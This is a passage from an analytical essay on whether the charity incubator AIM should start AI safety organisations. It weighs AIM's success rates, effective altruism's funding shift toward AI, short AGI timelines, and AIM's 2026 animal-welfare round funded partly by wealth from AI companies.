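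AIM could also pair an entrepreneur with an AI safety researcher, which even the sceptical commenter on Kidd's post thought was fine. AIM's programme is partly meant to help people find co-founders with different skills. But it would be hard to persuade good researchers to apply to an organisation where, in 2023, nobody considered AI the top priority.

AIM is also used to projects that waste money when they fail. Savoie said in the 2025 session that charities worry too much about causing harm, which is rare, and too little about being inefficient. Harm is easier to imagine in AI safety. A commenter on Kidd's post recalled that the clearest effect of several years spent recruiting people to the field was that one person became convinced AI mattered, left an unrelated job, and went to OpenAI to make its models more capable. An incubator whose staff know the field well might prevent some of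 these mistakes, which is another reason to doubt that AIM should run one.

AIM's success rate may not carry over either. Savoie told Greenberg in 2023 that about two in five of its charities became big successes, a little above his later estimate of one in three. (A recruitment post by Charity Entrepreneurship calls all of them "field-leading", which is much more generous.)

In 2023 he counted a charity as a big success if it was on course for a charity evaluator's recommendation, or if informed people considered it a leader in its field. AI safety has no evaluator that can do what GiveWell does. Another commenter on Kidd's post said that AI safety founders get their feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and peers in the San Francisco Bay Area. A charity could impress all of these groups without reducing the risks from AI.

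Suppose AIM had no advantage in AI safety, so that only one in ten of its AI safety charities became a leader, the rate Savoie gives for other founders in the movement. Every ten places it moved to AI safety would then produce one leading AI safety charity instead of about 3.3 leading health or animal welfare charities. The move would be worthwhile only if a leading AI safety charity did more than about 3.3 times as much good as a leading health or animal welfare charity.

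That drawback matters if the causes are close in value, as Savoie thinks his top causes are, but it is small for anyone who accepts the hundredfold advantage that the microdoom models estimate for AI safety. AIM's lack of experience in AI is therefore a good reason to stay out only for people who doubt such estimates.

### The dispute over Founding to Give

Yanni complained about AIM's move into business start-ups through Founding to Give, its programme for people who want to start businesses and donate much of what they earn. Yanni noted that such start-ups already face extreme competition, and suspected that insiders knew why AI safety start-ups were so difficult but kept quiet to avoid shaming the people who had failed. This suspicion was partly unfair, because the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project and Snodin had both described their problems at length in public, although they shared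 more detailed accounts only with people who asked.

Several commenters preferred the simpler explanation that AIM does not think AI safety is a good enough cause. One added that no organisation has a duty to work on somebody else's favourite cause, and another said that AIM's donors and staff know its focus and have made sacrifices for that work. Someone else replied that if some causes are better than others, people can reasonably dispute AIM's ranking.

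Other replies questioned whether AI safety needed AIM's help. One commenter thought new organisations in the field found money more easily than new health or animal charities, citing Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory that received over $20 million from EA sources in roughly its first two years. But Redwood is a single, well-connected laboratory and not a typical case, and Snodin's team had found funders cautious.

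Another commenter said that technical AI safety was short of people who could manage research, so a new laboratory would compete with existing ones for managers. Savoie expects a tenth animal charity to cause much the same problem. If the commenter is right, even AIM's first AI safety laboratory would mostly take people away from other laboratories, though a charity working on policy or careers might not.

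Founding to Give fits with cause plurality, since donations from a business can support charities in any cause. But it makes it harder for AIM to justify avoiding AI safety on the grounds that others already work in the field or that its own experience lies elsewhere, because both were also true of for-profit start-ups.

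## How AIM has responded to effective altruism's turn towards AI

AIM's choice of causes was already unusual when Savoie answered Yanni in 2023, and it has become more unusual since, because some of effective altruism's most influential organisations have moved towards AI.

### The movement's turn

80,000 Hours made the most explicit change, in March 2025. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) wrote that AI companies might plausibly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2030. 80,000 Hours kept its older advice on other causes online, but put its new effort into helping people work on the arrival of AGI.

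Money moved in the same direction. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that EA's network of grantmakers and fundraisers directed about $2 billion to charities in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. The share for global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, rose from about 20% to about 30%. Most of that came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025:

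| Approximate share in 2025 | All EA funding | Coefficient Giving | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| Global catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Among all other donors, the share of giving that went to catastrophic risks halved, from about 20% to 10%. The amount given to those risks hardly changed, but giving to global health roughly doubled. So the turn towards AI has not deprived AIM's causes of money.

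Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The chief executive, Alexander Berger, used to oversee its global health and wellbeing grants, and at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He now regards continued fast progress in AI as the default.

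Individual members of the movement are more evenly split. When about 1,850 of them rated causes in 2024, 35% called AI risks a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty and 21% for animal welfare. Global health was the clear favourite in 2015.

William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the movement is at a crossroads. Some people expect it to fade away as AI safety becomes a movement of its own, while others want it to refocus on "classic" causes such as global health and animals. MacAskill would rather EA took on the neglected problems of a world with AGI, such as the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. AIM has stayed with the classic causes throughout, and when it advertised for Savoie's successor, it listed its core causes as global health and development, animal welfare and meta.

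### Savoie's "worrying trend"

Savoie commented on an earlier stage of this shift in his April 2023 interview on Clearer Thinking. When Greenberg remarked that AIM's causes set Savoie apart from a movement that was turning to longtermism, Savoie called this "a worrying trend". He placed himself in the "classic EA camp", which he associated with more frugal habits and with problems that are easier to measure, such as animal welfare and poverty. He thought his view was more common than it looked, because the people who hold it are busy working on those problems and seldom write on the EA Forum or go on podcasts.

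He objected to people relying on expected-value calculations and following a few prominent thinkers too closely. When Greenberg asked him for advice for people in EA, he told them to "defer less". He did not, however, want the movement to shut out longtermist causes.

The 2024 figures suggest he was right about how common his view was. People who were asked how EA should divide its resources gave, on average, about 37% to near-term causes that help humans, 24% to near-term causes that help animals, and 35% to longtermist causes, which included catastrophic risks. The people most involved in EA gave longtermist causes 39%, and the less involved gave them 30%. If the most involved also write most of the online debate, that debate would make AI look more popular than it is.

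But the same figures weaken his objection as applied to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, support for prioritising AI rose while agreement with longtermism fell slightly. Longtermists still give AI a higher priority than other people do, but the growing interest in AI does not seem to come from growing concern for the far future. Many people now expect drastic change within a decade or so, which would affect AIM's own charities.

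### If transformative AI comes soon

Transformative AI means AI that could drastically change economies and societies. If it is near, a charity that needs ten years to succeed may not have that long, and its earlier gains may not last. In *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, Häberli (2025) wanted every health and animal project to show that it could cope with a world that AI had reshaped within 10 to 15 years, but did not conclude that everyone should work on AI safety.

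Conrad (2026), who makes grants for alternative proteins, makes a more urgent case in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*. Conrad thinks there is at least a 50% chance of AGI or transformative AI within six years, and that funders outside AI are acting as if there were not. Conrad compares this with the 2024 US election, when global health donors knew that Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning. Most had not prepared for what the result might mean, and the administration's cuts to foreign aid took them by surprise.

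Six years matters because of how long AIM's charities take to start and grow. Founders in the February 2027 round who use the full three months of exploration will receive seed funding in July at the earliest. The Shrimp Welfare Project, one of AIM's greatest successes, started in 2021 and took about five years to reach its present scale. A new charity that grew as fast would reach that scale in about 2032. Conrad estimates at least a 50% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then.

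The usual reply is that helping people or animals before then is still very valuable. A bed net lasts about three years, and a child who avoids malaria in 2028 has benefited whatever happens in 2035. In a comment on Häberli's post, Vasco Grilo argued that the Shrimp Welfare Project would be extremely cost-effective even if the world were certain to end in ten years, and put it at about 64,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. That estimate depends heavily on how much a shrimp can suffer, so it is the sort Savoie tells people to distrust, but the point about timing does not depend on it. Even Yanni, who works on AI safety, commented that the alternative would be animal projects that produce results within five years.

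In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and West (2025) added a second reply, that nobody can predict what today's projects will do after AI transforms the world. They expect little about the world to be the same by about 2035, but they concluded, after roughly two days' work, that AI did not yet justify radical changes in the animal welfare field. They would count a project's effects after the transformation as approximately zero unless there were a specific reason to expect them to last. This rules out most of the speculative projects people have proposed for helping animals in a world transformed by AI.

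For example, advocates might persuade a company to train its current models to oppose factory farming. Later models might not inherit this attitude, factory farms might have disappeared by then, and competition might matter more than any AI system's values. Lizka and West reject the argument that the stakes are large enough to justify the attempt even if the chance of success is tiny, because the effects could just as easily be harmful. Savoie's threshold for evidence leads to much the same conclusion.

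However, their rule also reduces the value of ordinary animal charities. If McDonald's promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, Lizka and West would count only the years before AI transforms the economy, since the promise might mean nothing afterwards. One analysis of such campaigns in Poland assumed that commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. An adjustment for AI, which Lizka and West call oversimplified, reduced the figure to nine. If the hens benefit equally each year, this cuts the campaigns' estimated benefit to about a quarter.

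Winning reforms quickly also becomes more valuable. Suppose a reform has a 2% chance of becoming irrelevant each year, which is roughly what the 37-year estimate implies. A five-year delay in winning it then reduces its expected benefit by about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). If the chance is 10% a year, the same delay reduces the benefit by about 41%.

This is a problem for parts of AIM's programme. Training brick kiln workers reduces smoke almost at once, but a charity that promotes economic growth might wait many years for results. AIM's listed factors for choosing animal problems do not include how soon a solution would produce results. AIM could easily add this factor without taking a position on AI safety.

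### Advocates who want to go further

Some animal advocates think choosing faster projects isn't enough. In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Harris (2025) urged them to change their plans. Harris accepted that focusing on immediate results was reasonable, and gave the Shrimp Welfare Project's work with farmers as a good example, but was less optimistic about this approach than about the alternatives. If all advocates focus on immediate results, factory farming is less likely to be near its end when transformative AI arrives, and its survival at that point could matter far more than a few years of better conditions.

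Harris's alternatives included removing legal barriers to cultivated meat before AI makes it cheap, and getting AI developers to care about animals. Advocates could also leave animal work for AI safety, as Harris largely has. In *The Tsunami is Coming*, Aidan Kankyoku similarly warned that AI could undo advocates' work unless they changed course. Nobody on AIM's staff appears to have published a view on the question, even in a personal capacity.

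The first alternative would suit AIM best. Lobbying for fair rules on cultivated meat is the kind of policy work its charities already do, and it would be useful even if AI progressed slowly. The second alternative is much harder to defend against Lizka and West's objections.

The replies show that health and animal work keeps much of its value if transformative AI is near, but they don't settle whether AIM should start AI safety charities, which might still be worth more. A commenter told Conrad it seemed odd to accept such short timelines without reconsidering whether to work in another field. Conrad agreed, and admitted that adapting one's existing work might be a form of denial, but thought that most grantmakers would be more useful in the fields they knew, an argument AIM could also make about its staff.

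The earlier comparison of success rates suggested that AIM would need a leading AI safety charity to do at least 3.3 times as much good as its usual successes. If short timelines cut the value of its usual charities to a quarter, an AI safety charity that once looked equally good would now look four times as good, which is more than enough. But AI safety charities would face the same deadline. One that AIM launched in 2028, after a year spent learning the field, might have only four years to have an effect on Conrad's timeline. Short timelines are therefore a better reason to support existing AI safety organisations than to ask a newcomer to create more.

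### The animal round and AI money

AIM changed its plans in 2026 in favour of animals. On 22 May, Aidan Alexander of AIM and Aaron Boddy, co-founder of the Shrimp Welfare Project, announced in *Why now might be the best time ever* (2026) that AIM would run its first round solely for animal charities. They said AIM had previously been able to start only two to four animal charities a year, because it lacked enough top founders and the charities struggled to raise money once they had outgrown their seed grants.

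The limits on talent and funding had both eased. An unusually high number of the best applicants to a recent programme wanted to work on animals, and the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which pools donations for animal charities, had received more money in six months than in the previous six years. There were too few proven ideas to spend it on. AIM had also long suspected that a round devoted to one cause would produce more leading charities than a mixed one.

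A reader asked where the new money was coming from. Alexander, who claimed little inside knowledge, replied on 29 May that some foundations had decided to spend their funds faster and that the Animal Welfare Fund had put more effort into attracting donors. Alexander also said that several people who earn in order to give had become rich through equity in AI companies or investments in related businesses.

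So AI is one of several causes of the animal round, because it increased donors' wealth. Lizka and West had recommended raising money from people who had invested in AI, and AIM is well placed to try. It is strongly encouraging its new founders to spend time in San Francisco, near the movement's biggest funders. Their visit will coincide with a summit held by Sentient Futures, a group formerly called AI for Animals, so they will probably hear arguments like Harris's there. But none of the example problems AIM has published for the round involves AI.

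Alexander and Boddy wrote that AIM was as excited about global health as ever, and aimed to make its late 2027 cohort particularly large to start as many health and development charities as possible that year. It plans to launch more than ever in 2028. The late 2027 programme will cover health systems, livelihoods and economic growth, including some of the slower work most at risk if AI timelines are short.

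Nobody knows how much people newly rich from AI will give. Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on farm animals, wrote in *The AI Windfall* that they had already given tens of millions of dollars to help factory-farmed animals in 2026, and that many planned to give much more. For comparison, *Preparing the Animal Movement for AGI* (Kankyoku, 2026) puts the whole animal movement's budget at about $300 million a year. Conrad thought an Anthropic stock market listing could bring in enough to double funding for animals or global health, even if most of the money went to AI safety. Moore is more cautious, and is unsure when the money will arrive and how closely donors will follow EA's principles in spending it.

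Bollard recommended AIM's round to anyone with an entrepreneurial streak, but warned that the new funding could dry up if AI stocks crashed. If AI advances quickly, AI investors will probably have more to give, but new animal charities will have less time to use the money before the world changes. The charities may have decades to work if progress stalls, but lose some of their richest supporters.

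AIM is choosing ideas partly for their potential to grow fast, so a crash in 2028 or 2029 could leave its new charities with large plans and no funding. In the 2023 interview, Savoie took a similar lesson from the collapse of FTX and said he would rather see many independent funders than heavy dependence on a few. Bollard suggests that donors without AI fortunes can help by making longer commitments.
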